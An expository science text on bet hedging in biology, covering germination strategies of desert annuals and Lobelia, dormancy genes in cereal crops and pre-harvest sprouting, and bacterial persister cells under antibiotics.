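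| Site | Average winter rain | Predicted best fraction | Average fraction observed | Lowest and highest winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 69 mm | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0 and 0.97 |
| Gila Bend | 99 mm | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.06 and 0.89 |
| Organ Pipe | 142 mm | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.53 and 0.81 |
| Florence | 171 mm | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.54 and 0.84 |

The averages rise with rainfall, roughly as the model predicts, but the variation from winter to winter is a problem for a model with one fixed fraction. At Sentinel, almost nothing sprouted in two winters with less than 10 mm of rain, but 97% of seeds sprouted in the El Niño winter of 1997–98. The model excludes winters too dry for sprouting. Without those two dry winters, Sentinel's average rises to 0.58, far above the predicted 0.10, although two winters are too few to show much.

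Clauss and Venable also watered seeds from different sites under the same conditions. Seeds from drier sites had less restrictive requirements for sprouting than seeds from wetter sites, the opposite of what we would expect if plants in drier places had evolved to keep more seeds dormant. The low fractions at dry sites therefore arise partly because the desert seldom provides enough water, not only because seeds stay dormant. Clauss and Venable conclude that the seeds' responses and the local weather together produce the pattern that bet hedging predicts. This is a reasonable reading, but a population whose seeds stay dormant even when water is plentiful would be stronger evidence.

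The longest test comes from Tumamoc Hill in Tucson, where researchers have followed desert annuals for decades. In 2007 Lawrence Venable compared ten species using 22 years of data. He measured a species' success each year as the share of seedlings that survived to reproduce, multiplied by the number of seeds per survivor. In species whose success varied more from year to year, a smaller share of seeds germinated on average. According to the Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks*, the success of these species also depended most on rainfall in the growing season.

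A comparison of ten species cannot show which trait came first. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size* (2023) points out that risky growth could be a consequence of dormancy instead of the reason for it. In its model, the seed bank is a fixed refuge, and selection acts on how plants grow after they sprout. A species with a large seed bank can survive with growth that does very well in wet years and fails in dry ones, because a failure wipes out only a small part of the population. The correlation on Tumamoc Hill fits either process, and both may operate at once.

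In 2014 Jennifer Gremer and Venable built a population model for each of 12 species from the long-term counts. Delayed germination met the strict definition of bet hedging in all 12. The models predicted the observed germination fractions well only when they included crowding.

If most seeds sprout after a wet autumn, the seedlings compete for water and space, and each leaves fewer seeds. A seed that waits may come up in a year with fewer neighbours and do better. The best fraction of seeds to sprout each year therefore depends on what the other plants do, so researchers look for an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a fraction that no other fraction can beat once the whole population uses it. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* (2019) adds that the value of waiting also depends on how often seeds die in the soil, which varies with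 traits such as the thickness of the seed coat.

### Seeds from the same fruit that sprout weeks apart

A population can contain seeds that sprout early and seeds that sprout late because its plants differ genetically, which is the kind of variation seen in the finches. That explanation is unlikely for seeds from a single plant of *Lobelia inflata*, a small North American herb of paths and cleared forest, because it fertilises itself and its seeds are nearly identical genetically. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* (Abley, Goswami and Locke, 2024) describes an experiment in which even seeds from the first two fruits of one plant sprouted over 52 days in constant, favourable conditions. Some other seeds did not sprout until a spell of cold had broken their dormancy.

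In a field experiment published in 2009, Andrew Simons tested whether this spread is worth having by manipulating when *Lobelia* seeds germinated and comparing survival across 70 intervals in five seasons. The best time differed greatly from season to season, and a single season often had several good periods separated by bad ones. Simons then calculated how much spread these conditions would favour, and found the conditions variable enough to account for the spread that individual plants show. The comparison is unusual because it tests the amount of hedging as well as its direction.

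Abley and colleagues also gave a simple laboratory demonstration with thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a weed that plant geneticists use as a standard species. They used seven highly inbred lines whose seeds sprout at about the same time and nine whose seeds sprout over a longer period. Thirty minutes at 49 °C kills seedlings but leaves unsprouted seeds unharmed. When the heat came five or eight days after sowing, a larger share of seedlings in the variable lines were alive at the end, because most seeds in the uniform lines had already sprouted and were killed by the heat.

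One weakness is that a line whose seeds *all* sprouted late would also have survived the heat shock. The experiment shows the advantage of having some late seeds, and a wide spread is only one way to get them. In a field study in Kentucky, Donohue (2005) found that among thale cress seeds dispersed in June, genotypes with more spread in their timing had higher fitness, but only because more spread went with later germination, and most seeds there were sprouting too early. Shifting all of them later would have brought the same benefit, so the spread need not have helped by reducing risk.

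Abley and colleagues propose a way that one genotype could make both kinds of seed, though they say biologists still know little about how seeds in one batch come to differ. In the variable thale cress lines, a single pod contains the full range of germination times, and a seed's position in the pod makes no difference. Two plant hormones control whether a seed sprouts. Abscisic acid blocks sprouting, gibberellic acid promotes it, and each suppresses the other. Because of this mutual suppression, they suggest, a small chance difference between two neighbouring seeds could grow until one sprouts and the other stays dormant. Biologists do know of genes that set the general level of dormancy, such as the well-studied *DOG1* ("delay of germination"), which makes seeds more sensitive to abscisic acid.

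Dormancy also responds to cues. In *Playing smart vs. playing safe*, Simons (2014) exposed seeds from five *Lobelia* populations to 25 temperatures from 5 to 29 °C and recorded which seeds sprouted and when. Plants whose germination fraction responded more strongly to temperature tended to show less random spread in timing, after Simons adjusted for differences in total germination. This suggests that plasticity and hedging are partly alternatives, but the evidence is thin because the relationship was not significant without that adjustment. Simons also found no genetic variation within populations in any of the traits, so the study cannot show that selection produced this trade-off.

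### Dormancy that evolved in the laboratory

Field studies measure plants that have already evolved. Graham, Smith and Simons (2014) instead watched dormancy evolve in a bread mould, in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*. The mould makes spores that either germinate or stay dormant, much like seeds. They set up five regimes that differed only in how often unpredictable bad years occurred, and followed 88 separate samples from 12 genetic lineages.

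The experiment tested whether selection maximises the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean. If it maximises the arithmetic mean, dormancy should fall to zero whenever bad years are expected less than half the time. If it maximises the geometric mean, the dormant fraction should end up in proportion to the frequency of bad years, even when they are fairly rare. The results fitted the geometric mean. Dormancy fell in samples that started with too high a dormant fraction and rose in those that started with too low a one.

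This is the cleanest test of Cohen's prediction, because the researchers controlled how often bad years came and how they affected spores, instead of estimating their frequency from weather records. The experiment shows that selection follows the geometric mean when the model's conditions hold, but it does not establish whether they hold in a desert or a forest clearing.

### What would count as proof, and a plant that fails the test

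In 2011 Simons proposed a ranking of evidence for bet hedging, which *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* summarises. It has six categories, each more convincing than the last:

1. a description of a trait that might be a hedge
2. measurements showing that the relevant conditions vary
3. evidence that genotypes differ in how variable their offspring are, or a genetic mechanism for the variability
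4. measured effects of the different forms on fitness
5. experiments showing that the trait raises geometric mean fitness when conditions fluctuate
6. a match between the observed amount of variability and the amount that theory predicts.

The fruit fly study that uses this list places its own evidence in the first three categories. The bread mould experiment provides the last two kinds of evidence, but in artificial conditions. The *Lobelia* field experiment and the models of desert annuals compare the spread observed in the wild with the spread predicted, which makes them stronger than most studies of bet hedging. The ranking is useful because the early categories are easy to satisfy. Almost every plant varies in germination and almost every place has variable weather, so a biologist who stopped at the second category could find bet hedging nearly anywhere.

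The seeds of *Clarkia xantiana*, a winter annual from California, often wait more than a year to germinate, and the plant's success varies widely between years, so it looks like a textbook case of bet hedging. Gregor-Fausto Siegmund and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 15 years of population counts and three years of germination experiments in the field. Delayed germination raised long-term fitness in only 7 of the 20 populations. The best germination fractions, according to their model, were two to five times those they observed, which means many more seeds were waiting than bet hedging could justify. Populations with greater risks also did not have the lower germination fractions that bet hedging predicts.

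A rare catastrophe could not explain the gap, even if the 15 years of counts did not include one. A disaster that comes once in 50 years on average has only about a 26% chance of occurring in any 15-year period, but by Cohen's formula, when yields are high, a total failure that rare justifies holding back only about 2% of seeds. Failures would have to occur in most years to justify holding back most seeds, and failures that frequent would show up in 15 years of counts.

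Crowding is a better candidate explanation. The *Clarkia* model left it out, and Gremer and Venable's models of desert annuals also failed to match the observed germination fractions until they included it. If crowding reduces the return from good years in *Clarkia* too, the best fraction would be lower than the model predicted. That remains to be shown, and the effect would have to be large to close a two- to fivefold gap.

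Competition between relatives could add to the effect. Seeds from one plant often land close together, and if they all sprout in the same season, they compete with their siblings for water and light. A parent can then leave more descendants if some of its seeds wait, even where every year is equally good. Cenzer (2022) notes that biologists sometimes call dormancy "dispersal in time" because it spreads offspring over years as dispersal spreads them over places. Seeds that travel far compete less with their siblings, and their parent also has less need of dormancy as protection against a local disaster, for the same reason that hedging was weaker in Yasui's simulations when patches had independent conditions.

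Some seeds may also stay dormant in a given autumn in response to cues such as temperature, moisture or day length. If the cue predicts a poor season, waiting is plasticity that raises average success. If the cue predicts nothing, waiting may be a harmless or even harmful side effect of how seeds work. Counting the seeds left in the soil is not enough to distinguish these possibilities from bet hedging.

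None of this undermines Cohen's mathematics, which the bread mould experiment supports, but the *Clarkia* result limits what one can infer from a dormant seed. There is good evidence that dormancy works as a hedge for the desert annuals on Tumamoc Hill and for *Lobelia*. Nobody has done the work needed to show it for most other plants.

### Why crop seeds stopped waiting

Dormancy is useful only if conditions sometimes turn bad. Blath, Hermann and Slowik (2021) proved a version of this in *A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks*, for a simple population in which each active individual either splits in two or dies. If conditions are constant and good enough for the population to grow, adding a dormant state always lowers the population's chance of survival, because dormant individuals do not multiply and some die before they wake.

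Farming creates something close to these conditions. A farmer sows grain each year, harvests the plants that come up and keeps part of the harvest as seed. A grain that lies dormant misses the harvest. If it sprouts the following year, it may come up among a different crop, and the farmer may pull it out as a weed. After a failed harvest, the farmer can sow again from stored grain, so the store replaces the seed bank. In Cohen's formula, this brings p close to 1. When p equals 1, the best fraction is also 1, whatever Y and s are.

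Selection against waiting can then be very fast. Suppose a farmer begins with equal numbers of two types, one whose seeds all sprout and one that holds back 21% of its seeds, as in the earlier example. Every plant yields the same amount of grain, and seeds left in the soil never return to the farmer's store. For equal numbers of seeds sown, the waiting type therefore contributes 79 grains to the harvest for every 100 from the prompt type. After ten harvests it makes up about 9% of the crop, and after twenty less than 1%. Sowing and harvesting each year is enough to cause this change, even if the farmer never chooses individual plants or knows that the two types differ.

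Growers also have reasons to choose prompt seeds deliberately. Abley and colleagues explain that a predictable germination rate gives a farmer the right density of plants, which directly affects yield. In lettuce, a seedling that emerges a few days late is much smaller at harvest because young plants grow exponentially. Seed companies also treat seeds before sale so that they sprout together, a process called *priming*. Varied germination times protect a wild plant from a sudden drought, but they only reduce the yield for a grower who harvests the whole field on one day.

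Barley breeders have another reason to reduce dormancy. Brewers make malt by soaking the grain so that it begins to sprout, and dormant grain delays this. *Application of Genotyping-by-Sequencing for Analysis of Breeding Signatures in Russian Spring Barley* (2026) found traces of selection around *Qsd1* and *Qsd2*, two genes with a large effect on barley dormancy. Each gene has a long-dormancy version and a short-dormancy version. The short-dormancy version of *Qsd1* arose in cultivated barley and became popular with the malting industry.

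*Qsd2*, also known as *MKK3*, carries the instructions for an enzyme that passes signals inside the cell. Morten Jørgensen and colleagues traced its history in *Postdomestication selection of MKK3 shaped seed dormancy* (2026). Barley varieties differ in how many copies of the gene they have and in how active the enzyme is, and the combination of the two is the main control on their dormancy. Jørgensen and colleagues found evidence that growers favoured different combinations as climates changed. Dormancy therefore kept changing after barley was domesticated, and growers in different places ended up with different amounts of it.

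### Grain that sprouts before the harvest

Dormancy also stops ripe grain from sprouting while it is still on the plant, which the farmer's store cannot do. If warm, wet weather arrives just before harvest, grain with little dormancy begins to grow in the ear, which growers call *pre-harvest sprouting*. The sprouting grain breaks down its own starch, so wheat makes poor flour and barley may no longer be fit for malting. Jørgensen and colleagues put the losses in cereals at more than a billion US dollars a year. Losses are likely to grow as temperatures rise and extreme weather becomes more common, according to a news release on EurekAlert!, a science news service.

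A cereal grower wants every grain to stay dormant through the harvest and then sprout after sowing. A variety can meet both needs because dormancy usually fades in dry storage, so it could have enough dormancy to last through a wet August and very little by the time the farmer sows it. Breeders who restore this kind of dormancy do not restore the wild plant's bet hedging, which spreads germination over years.

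Crops have kept more dormancy in some regions than in others. Long-dormancy versions of the barley genes remain common where the weather is warm and rainy as the grain ripens. Wheat shows a similar pattern. *Validation of QTLs for Resistance to Pre-Harvest Sprouting* (2025) examined 200 European winter wheat varieties and found a version of the gene *TaSdr-B1* associated with stronger dormancy in only 4% of them. The same version is common in Japan, Australia, Argentina and southern China. Regular wet harvests could explain part of this difference, because growers see the damage that weak dormancy causes, but varieties also differ between regions because breeders started from different stocks.

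Because of these regional differences, a version of a gene that has become rare in one country's wheat may be common in another's, and breeders can cross the two. In 326 Chinese winter wheats, the high-dormancy version of *TaSdr-B1* reduced germination in tests of fresh grain, and the reduction was greater in varieties that also carried a protective version of another gene, *TaPHS1*. *Current Insights into Weak Seed Dormancy and Pre-Harvest Sprouting in Crop Species* (2024) reports that researchers have linked more than 250 regions of the wheat genome to resistance to sprouting, though a few of them account for a large part of the natural variation. One of these few is *TaPHS1*, where the gene responsible is wheat's counterpart of barley's *MKK3*, so the same gene accounts for much of the difference in dormancy in both crops.

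Researchers can also restore dormancy by editing genes. *Translating research on seed dormancy and germination from Arabidopsis to temperate cereals* (2026) describes barley in which they disabled *Qsd1*, *Qsd2* or both, and in each case the grain took longer to sprout. Bread wheat has three copies of *Qsd1*, one in each of its three sets of chromosomes, and disabling all three produced much deeper dormancy. In the field, the edited wheat's dormancy varied with the variety and with the weather while the grain was forming. It was mostly moderate in varieties prone to sprouting that ripened in warm conditions. Moderate dormancy may suit growers, since grain with very deep dormancy would come up unevenly after sowing.

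## Bacterial persister cells

In a growing colony of bacteria, a few cells may stop dividing while their genetically identical neighbours carry on. These cells often survive an antibiotic that kills their neighbours, and microbiologists call the survivors *persisters*. They look like another case of diversified bet hedging. They are easier to experiment on than seeds, because bacteria can go through dozens of generations in a day and researchers can choose when the crises come. But some microbiologists argue that persisters are just malfunctioning cells.

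### Survival without resistance

A resistant bacterium carries an inherited change that lets it and its descendants grow in the presence of a drug. A persister does not grow in the drug but takes much longer to die. If the drug disappears in time, the cell starts dividing again, and its descendants are as sensitive to the drug as the cells that died. Microbiologists measure resistance by the lowest concentration of the drug that stops growth, and that concentration is the same for a culture grown from persisters as for the original culture.

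The usual explanation is that many antibiotics kill by corrupting a process that growing cells depend on. Penicillin and ampicillin, for example, disrupt cell wall construction, so they do little harm to a cell that is not building its wall.

Persisters are too rare to spot easily under a microscope, but researchers can detect them by counting survivors at intervals during treatment. Suppose a culture contains a billion normal cells and 10,000 persisters, and the drug cuts the normal cells tenfold every half hour but the persisters tenfold only every ten hours.

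| Hours of treatment | Normal cells | Persisters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 7,900 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 4,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, the number of surviving cells falls along a steep line for about two and a half hours and then along a much shallower one. A uniform population would give a single straight line, so the bend reveals a second kind of cell. Extending the shallow line back to the start of treatment gives the original number of persisters. *Phenotypic Plasticity, Bet-Hedging, and Androgen Independence in Prostate Cancer* describes how a culture grown from persisters dies off in the same two phases when treated again. This would not happen if the survivors were resistant mutants.

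### From Bigger's penicillin to single cells

The Irish physician Joseph Bigger discovered persisters in 1944 while testing penicillin on *Staphylococcus* bacteria. A few cells survived doses that killed all the others. When he grew new cultures from the survivors, penicillin again killed nearly all the cells. Other researchers already knew that penicillin does not kill cultures that have stopped growing, and Bigger suggested that the survivors were cells that happened not to be dividing.

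The subject then attracted little attention for decades. In 1983 Harris Moyed and Kevin Bertrand described mutants of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that produced far more persisters than usual, and traced the effect to a gene they named *hipA*, for "high persistence". In 2004 Nathalie Balaban and colleagues used these mutants to test Bigger's idea directly. They filmed the cells before, during and after a dose of ampicillin and saw that the survivors came from cells that had been growing slowly or not at all before the dose.

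They used mutants because the parent strain has only about one persister in 100,000 to a million cells, too few to film. Miyahara, Signorino-Gelo and colleagues point out in *Survival of ampicillin-treated uropathogenic Escherichia coli is independent of single-cell growth rates* (2026) that using mutants leaves open whether ordinary cells survive the same way.

Persisters also differ in when they become dormant. Some become dormant when a culture runs out of food, and are slow to wake when food returns. Others seem to become dormant at random during growth. Harms reports in *The Biology of Persister Cells in E. coli* that repeatedly diluting a growing culture steadily reduces the number of persisters, so most of them were left over from the earlier starvation. Biologists know much less about the cells that become dormant at random, although the standard mathematical model describes this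 kind.

### How often a cell should switch

In the model, a cell is either normal or dormant. While there is food and no drug, normal cells multiply at rate μ and dormant cells do not multiply at all. A normal cell becomes dormant at rate a, and a dormant cell wakes at rate b. If n is the number of normal cells and p the number of dormant ones,

dn/dt = μn − an + bp

dp/dt = an − bp.

Eventually, the two groups settle into a fixed ratio, and both grow at nearly the rate μ. The second equation then becomes μp ≈ an − bp, so p/n ≈ a/(μ + b). When cells wake much more slowly than they grow, this ratio is close to a/μ. *Population Dynamics of Bacterial Persistence* (Patra and Klumpp, 2013) shows how to use such a model to estimate the switching rates from cell counts.

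Now suppose that growth periods of length T alternate with doses of antibiotic, and that each dose kills essentially all the normal cells. The rate a affects the lineage in two ways. Switching slows growth, which multiplies the final number of cells by about e^(−aT). It also determines the share of cells that survive the dose, which is about a/μ. The logarithm of the number of survivors is therefore

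ln a − aT + terms that do not depend on a.

This is largest when a = 1/T, so that is the best rate. The same reasoning applies to the waking rate, b. Waking too early during a dose of length S removes a share of the persisters that grows with bS, but the number of cells that restart growth promptly afterwards is proportional to b. The best waking rate is therefore about 1/S.

In 2005 Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler derived a general form of this result, in which a cell should leave a state at a rate of roughly one divided by the duration of the environment that suits that state. *When to wake up?* explains that the rule is this simple because differences in growth rate compound exponentially, and that it holds only if each environment lasts more than a few generations.

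Carja and Plotkin (2017), in *The evolutionary advantage of heritable phenotypic heterogeneity*, reached a similar conclusion for populations of limited size. In their model, a cell inherits its parent's form with some probability, which they call *phenotypic memory*. When two environments alternated regularly, a new variable type was most likely to take over at an intermediate level of memory. The best level depended on how quickly the environments alternated and hardly at all on population size.

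### A very cheap form of insurance

In a culture of a billion cells, suppose one in 100,000 is a dormant persister. Only the normal cells multiply, so the culture grows at 99.999% of the rate it could reach without persisters. A short antibiotic dose that kills every normal cell leaves about 10,000 survivors. If cells double every 21 minutes, the survivors need about 17 doublings, or six hours, after waking to become a billion again.

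The desert annual in the earlier example gave up far more, about a fifth of its arithmetic mean fitness. Yet nearly the same rule determines the best dormant share in both cases. The annual's best share of waiting seeds was close to the chance of a bad year, one in five. For bacteria, the best share of dormant cells is 1/(μT), which is roughly the chance that a dose arrives within the next generation. If a culture doubles every 21 minutes and doses come about once in 50,000 hours of growth, or 144,000 generations, the best share is one persister in 100,000 cells.

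The annual plant in that example could not persist with so small a reserve. If it held back one seed in 100,000, a bad year would reduce its numbers by a factor of 200,000, and it would need more than five good years in a row to recover. Bacteria can recover from a tiny reserve because they multiply so many times between crises.

Persisters also reliably protect only large populations. A colony of 1,000 cells with the same share of persisters has about a 1% chance of containing at least one when the dose is given.

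Persister levels in natural populations range from one cell in 100 million to one in 100, according to Mathé-Hubert, Amia and colleagues (2022) in *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment*. *Extreme Antibiotic Persistence via Heterogeneity-Generating Mutations Targeting Translation* reports that almost every cell in starved cultures can survive some antibiotics. We can't infer past exposure to antibiotics from these figures, because dormancy also helps bacteria survive heat, acid, starvation and attack by viruses.

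Dormancy can also benefit a cell's relatives. Gardner, West and Griffin (2007), in *Is Bacterial Persistence a Social Trait?*, point out that a dormant cell leaves more food for its neighbours. Their model predicts more persistence where neighbours are closely related and food is scarce. Some dormancy could then be worthwhile even without a crisis, as with seeds that would otherwise compete with their siblings.

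The switching model also leaves out warning signals. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* (Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues, 2012) simulated organisms with two inherited probabilities, one of entering a protected state at random and one of entering it after a signal. Random switching evolved towards zero when a signal came before every crisis, but when some crises came without a signal, the best genotypes used both random and signalled switching. *E. coli* seems to do something similar. Harms notes that mild stress and dwindling food produce more persisters without making the whole population dormant, which combines plasticity with hedging.

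### Changing the schedule of crises

If persistence is an adaptation to crises, changing the schedule of crises should change it. In 2014 Ofer Fridman and colleagues exposed *E. coli* cultures to high concentrations of ampicillin at intervals, varying the length of exposure between cultures. The bacteria did not become resistant, but the time they took to start growing in fresh food evolved to match the length of the exposure, according to *Proteomic Study of the Survival and Resuscitation Mechanisms of Filamentous Persisters*. A cell that starts growing before the drug is gone usually dies, while one that starts long afterwards is outgrown by the others.

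This result shows that selection can adjust dormancy to the length of a crisis, but it is not a clear example of diversified bet hedging. If most cells in a culture delay their growth, they are all protected in the same way. Microbiologists use the term *tolerance* when most of a population is protected and *persistence* when only a small part of it survives.

In an experiment published in 2016, Bram Van den Bergh and colleagues varied the interval between doses. Cultures treated more often evolved higher levels of persisters, as the switching model predicts. For a culture that grows for 24 hours between doses, the formula puts the best share of persisters at about 2%.

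The change can be very fast. Mathé-Hubert and colleagues cite a rise of 100- to 1,000-fold after only two or three doses, in less than five days. To see how this can happen, suppose one cell in a million belongs to a mutant type that makes 1% persisters, while the rest make one in 100,000. Mutants are then 1,000 times as likely to survive each dose, so after two doses they are about as common as the original type.

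The trait declines much more slowly once antibiotic doses become rare or stop. According to Mathé-Hubert and colleagues, restoring the original level takes hundreds to thousands of generations because a small share of persisters slows population growth so little. If the original type grows 1% faster than the mutants but has fallen to one cell in a million, it needs about 2,000 generations to become as common as the mutants. A dose every few hundred generations could therefore maintain a level of persistence that looks wasteful almost all the time.

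*DEAD-box ATPase–marked condensates coordinate compartmentalized translation and antibiotic persistence* (2026) describes such mutations. Researchers repeatedly exposed *E. coli* to the antibiotic ertapenem at about a hundred times the concentration needed to stop the bacteria growing. Over several cycles, the drug became more than a hundred times less effective at killing them, but the concentration that stopped their growth did not change. In separate lines, selection had favoured mutations in the same gene, *serS*, although the mutants grew poorly even without the drug.

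### Switching that evolved from scratch

The bacteria in those experiments could already produce persisters. Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues showed in 2009 that random switching can also evolve in bacteria with no visible form of it. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment. Beaumont's team started 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium whose colonies normally look smooth, and moved each line back and forth between still and shaken tubes of broth.

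The researchers grew the bacteria in a tube for three days, then spread them on a plate. They threw out every colony that looked like the founding type, picked one colony of the most common new type, and used it to found the next tube. So every three days the established type was certain to be eliminated, and only a lineage that had produced a different type could continue.

For eight rounds, the lines survived through new mutations. In the ninth, two of the 12 lines produced a type that switched spontaneously between forming opaque and translucent colonies, and a colony of either kind gave rise to both. Most cells had a thick outer capsule in the opaque colonies and none in the translucent ones. In one line, the team traced the switching to a single change in *carB*, a gene for an enzyme that helps make the building blocks of DNA and proteins. The change probably makes the enzyme less effective.

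The same mutation also caused switching when the researchers put it into the original strain. But it could spread in the experiment only because earlier mutations had made the switching strain's immediate ancestor less fit than the original strain. So even when a single mutation can produce a hedge, the hedge may fail to spread if its competitors are too fit.

Founding each tube from a single colony also mattered. A switching type is at a disadvantage because some of its cells take the wrong form for the current tube, and in an undisturbed population faster-growing competitors would outgrow it. Rainey and colleagues argue that restarting from one colony removed those competitors and so cancelled the disadvantage. They call this explanation unproven, but a later mathematical model by Eric Libby and Paul Rainey supports it. In the model, switching types could invade from small numbers under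 a wide range of conditions, even when the rule against common types was imperfect. Whether the new form was different mattered more than how well it suited the next environment, and the same may be true of bacteria hiding from an immune system.

### Adaptation or accident

The experiments show that selection can change how often cells become dormant, but they don't show that it produced dormancy in the first place. The microbiologist Bruce Levin and colleagues have defended the rival view, which its supporters call "persistence as stuff happens". On this view, cells sometimes make mistakes in dividing or in running their metabolism, and a few of these mistakes leave a cell nearly inactive.

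*Pharmacodynamics, Population Dynamics, and the Evolution of Persistence in Staphylococcus aureus* presents the evidence for this view. Searches for a mutant that produces no persisters have failed, although many mutations raise or lower their number, as one would expect if many different faults could stop a cell from growing. The paper also raises an evolutionary objection. Occasional antibiotic doses can favour a persister-producing type that is already common, but a rare one will usually fail to become established, because dormancy slows its growth and it may have too few cells to include a persister when the dose comes.

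The *Pseudomonas* experiment partly addresses this objection, because a lineage that passes through a very small population does not stay rare. Infections often begin with few cells, and antibiotics reduce a population to a few survivors.

The failure to find persister-free mutants is weaker evidence against an evolved switch than it first appears. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2016), in *Stochasticity in the Genotype-Phenotype Map*, simulated small networks of reacting molecules that settle at random into one of two states. This randomness often survived mutations in single genes and even changes to the network itself. Persisters could therefore be as hard to eliminate by mutation if an evolved switch produces them as if many separate accidents do.

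Harms accepts that accidents account for a baseline of persisters but argues that anything above it is an evolved trait. Persister levels differ between strains and adapt to treatment schedules. *E. coli* from recurrent urinary infections produces more persisters than other urinary tract strains, and some strains from such infections carry a *hipA* mutation already known from laboratory work. This is good evidence that selection adjusts the level, but selection can also change a rate of accidents, so the evidence does not show how the trait began.

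Removing antibiotics for a very long time can test whether the level is an unavoidable minimum. Mathé-Hubert and colleagues used Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, in which 12 populations of *E. coli* have grown in the same antibiotic-free broth since 1988. They compared bacteria from generation 50,000 with their ancestors and found no significant change in persistence in 11 of the 12 populations.

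The exception was a population that had split into two coexisting types early in the experiment. One type, which feeds partly on acetate released by the other, had fewer persisters from generation 11,000 onwards when treated with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, but not when treated with ampicillin. The ancestral level was therefore not the lowest possible.

The other 11 populations are harder to interpret. Mathé-Hubert and colleagues expected selection in a constant environment to remove a form of hedging that slows growth, but the effect on growth may have been too small. If one cell in 100,000 was dormant and lost growth was the only disadvantage, a mutant without persisters would have increased relative to the others by only about 40% in 50,000 generations. The bacteria also ran out of food every day, so dormancy may have had some use throughout.

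### What the survivors were doing before the drug

Research published in 2026 complicates both accounts, because not all survivors were dormant when treatment began. Miyahara and colleagues filmed a strain of *E. coli* from a patient with a kidney infection, rather than a laboratory mutant. They tracked 24 cells that survived four hours of ampicillin and then regrew. Twenty had been growing and dividing normally before treatment. Of 16 cells that were not growing, 12 died or failed to recover, and none of the 17 slow-growing cells survived.

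The result rests on only 24 survivors and depends on conditions. When the researchers slowed growth by adding a sugar that the bacteria cannot use, 250 to 700 times as many cells survived in ordinary cultures, and about three quarters of the non-growing cells they filmed survived. The first result still matters for bet hedging, because if future survivors grow as fast as their neighbours, having them does not slow the population's growth. Their survival would then not count as a hedge, which by definition sacrifices something in ordinary times.

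Two other findings support this. The University of Oxford's *Fast-growing bacteria may be more likely to survive antibiotics than previously thought* (2026) reports cases in which fast-growing cells were more likely than slow ones to become persisters. *Quantifying treatment-emergent persisters reveals substantial drug-induced persistence along a tolerance spectrum* (2026) finds that the drug can produce most of the persisters, depending on how researchers diluted the culture beforehand. A cell that becomes dormant only after the drug is added is showing plasticity or damage, and the population did not give up growth beforehand to produce it.

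Balaban's group has since shown that an orderly shutdown and a breakdown can give the same result in a survival test. Rotem, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation between regulated and disrupted growth arrests allows tailoring of effective treatments*, stopped the growth of *E. coli* in two ways. They let some cultures run out of food gradually and gave others a chemical that imitates sudden starvation, which the cells could not adjust to properly. After a day, both groups survived ampicillin equally well.

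The two differed greatly in other respects. The gradually starved cells used little energy and all began growing soon after food returned. The disrupted cells kept a high metabolism, had leaky membranes and took hours to days to recover. A detergent killed the disrupted cells but not the gradually starved ones. Yet when the researchers supplied ampicillin together with food, the disrupted cells survived better, because the gradually starved cells promptly resumed growing and the drug killed them.

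Damage can therefore protect a cell as well as an evolved response does, at least against some drugs. This partly supports the accident view. But Rotem and colleagues imposed each kind of arrest on whole cultures, mostly of a strain with a weakened starvation response, so their experiment doesn't show how many persisters in an infection are damaged and how many have shut down in an orderly way.

Roberts, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *mGem*, question whether bacteria divide into growing and dormant cells. They argue that genetically identical bacteria in a long infection grow at many different rates, mostly slow, and that survival is a by-product of this variation. In *Salmonella*, disabling the known pathways to persistence did not stop cells from surviving two antibiotics, whereas slow growth predicted survival well. If so, bacteria need not have evolved a special dormant state.

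The variation itself could still be a hedge. A genotype whose cells vary more in growth rate might grow somewhat less in ordinary times but keep more cells alive through a dose. To show this, researchers would need the same kind of evidence as for the finches, inherited differences in how much growth rates vary, and would have to measure their effect over repeated doses.

Roberts and colleagues' proposal also fits poorly with the finding that normally growing cells made up most of the survivors in rich broth, though the proposal and the finding may apply to different conditions. Bacteria grow much more slowly in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that causes chronic lung infections, than in broth. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* mostly doubles every 100 to 200 minutes there, and *Staphylococcus aureus* from such lungs may take days. Laboratory studies of survival have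 mostly used cells that double within minutes or hours, or cells that do not grow at all. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis remains largely untested in human infections, because researchers have rarely measured growth and survival together in infected tissue.

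## How traits are lost between crises

Eleven of the 12 *E. coli* populations in Lenski's experiment kept their persisters through 50,000 generations without antibiotics. Bacteria lose the ability to form spores much more easily. *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium, responds to hunger or crowding by turning some of its cells into spores, dormant cells with a tough coat that survive heat and long starvation. Many kinds of fault can produce a persister by stopping a cell from growing, but building a spore takes a large set of genes working together, and mutations in a number of those genes can each weaken or end the ability.

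When organisms do not need a trait, selection stops removing mutants that lack it. Biologists call this *relaxed selection*. A trait needed only in crises is lost unless the next crisis comes while some organisms still carry it. How long the trait lasts between crises depends mainly on how often mutations disable it and how much the mutants gain by losing it.

### Six thousand generations without spores

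Heather Maughan and colleagues grew five populations of *B. subtilis* for 6,000 generations in conditions where the cells did not need spores. In 2007 they published an analysis of how the populations had lost the ability to make them.

A population can lose a trait like this in two main ways. Mutations that disable it may arise in a few cells each generation and accumulate because they do no harm. Or selection may drive the loss, because cells that lack the trait no longer put resources into it and so leave more descendants. Either process can produce a population that makes no spores, so the researchers had to tell them apart by their speed and pattern.

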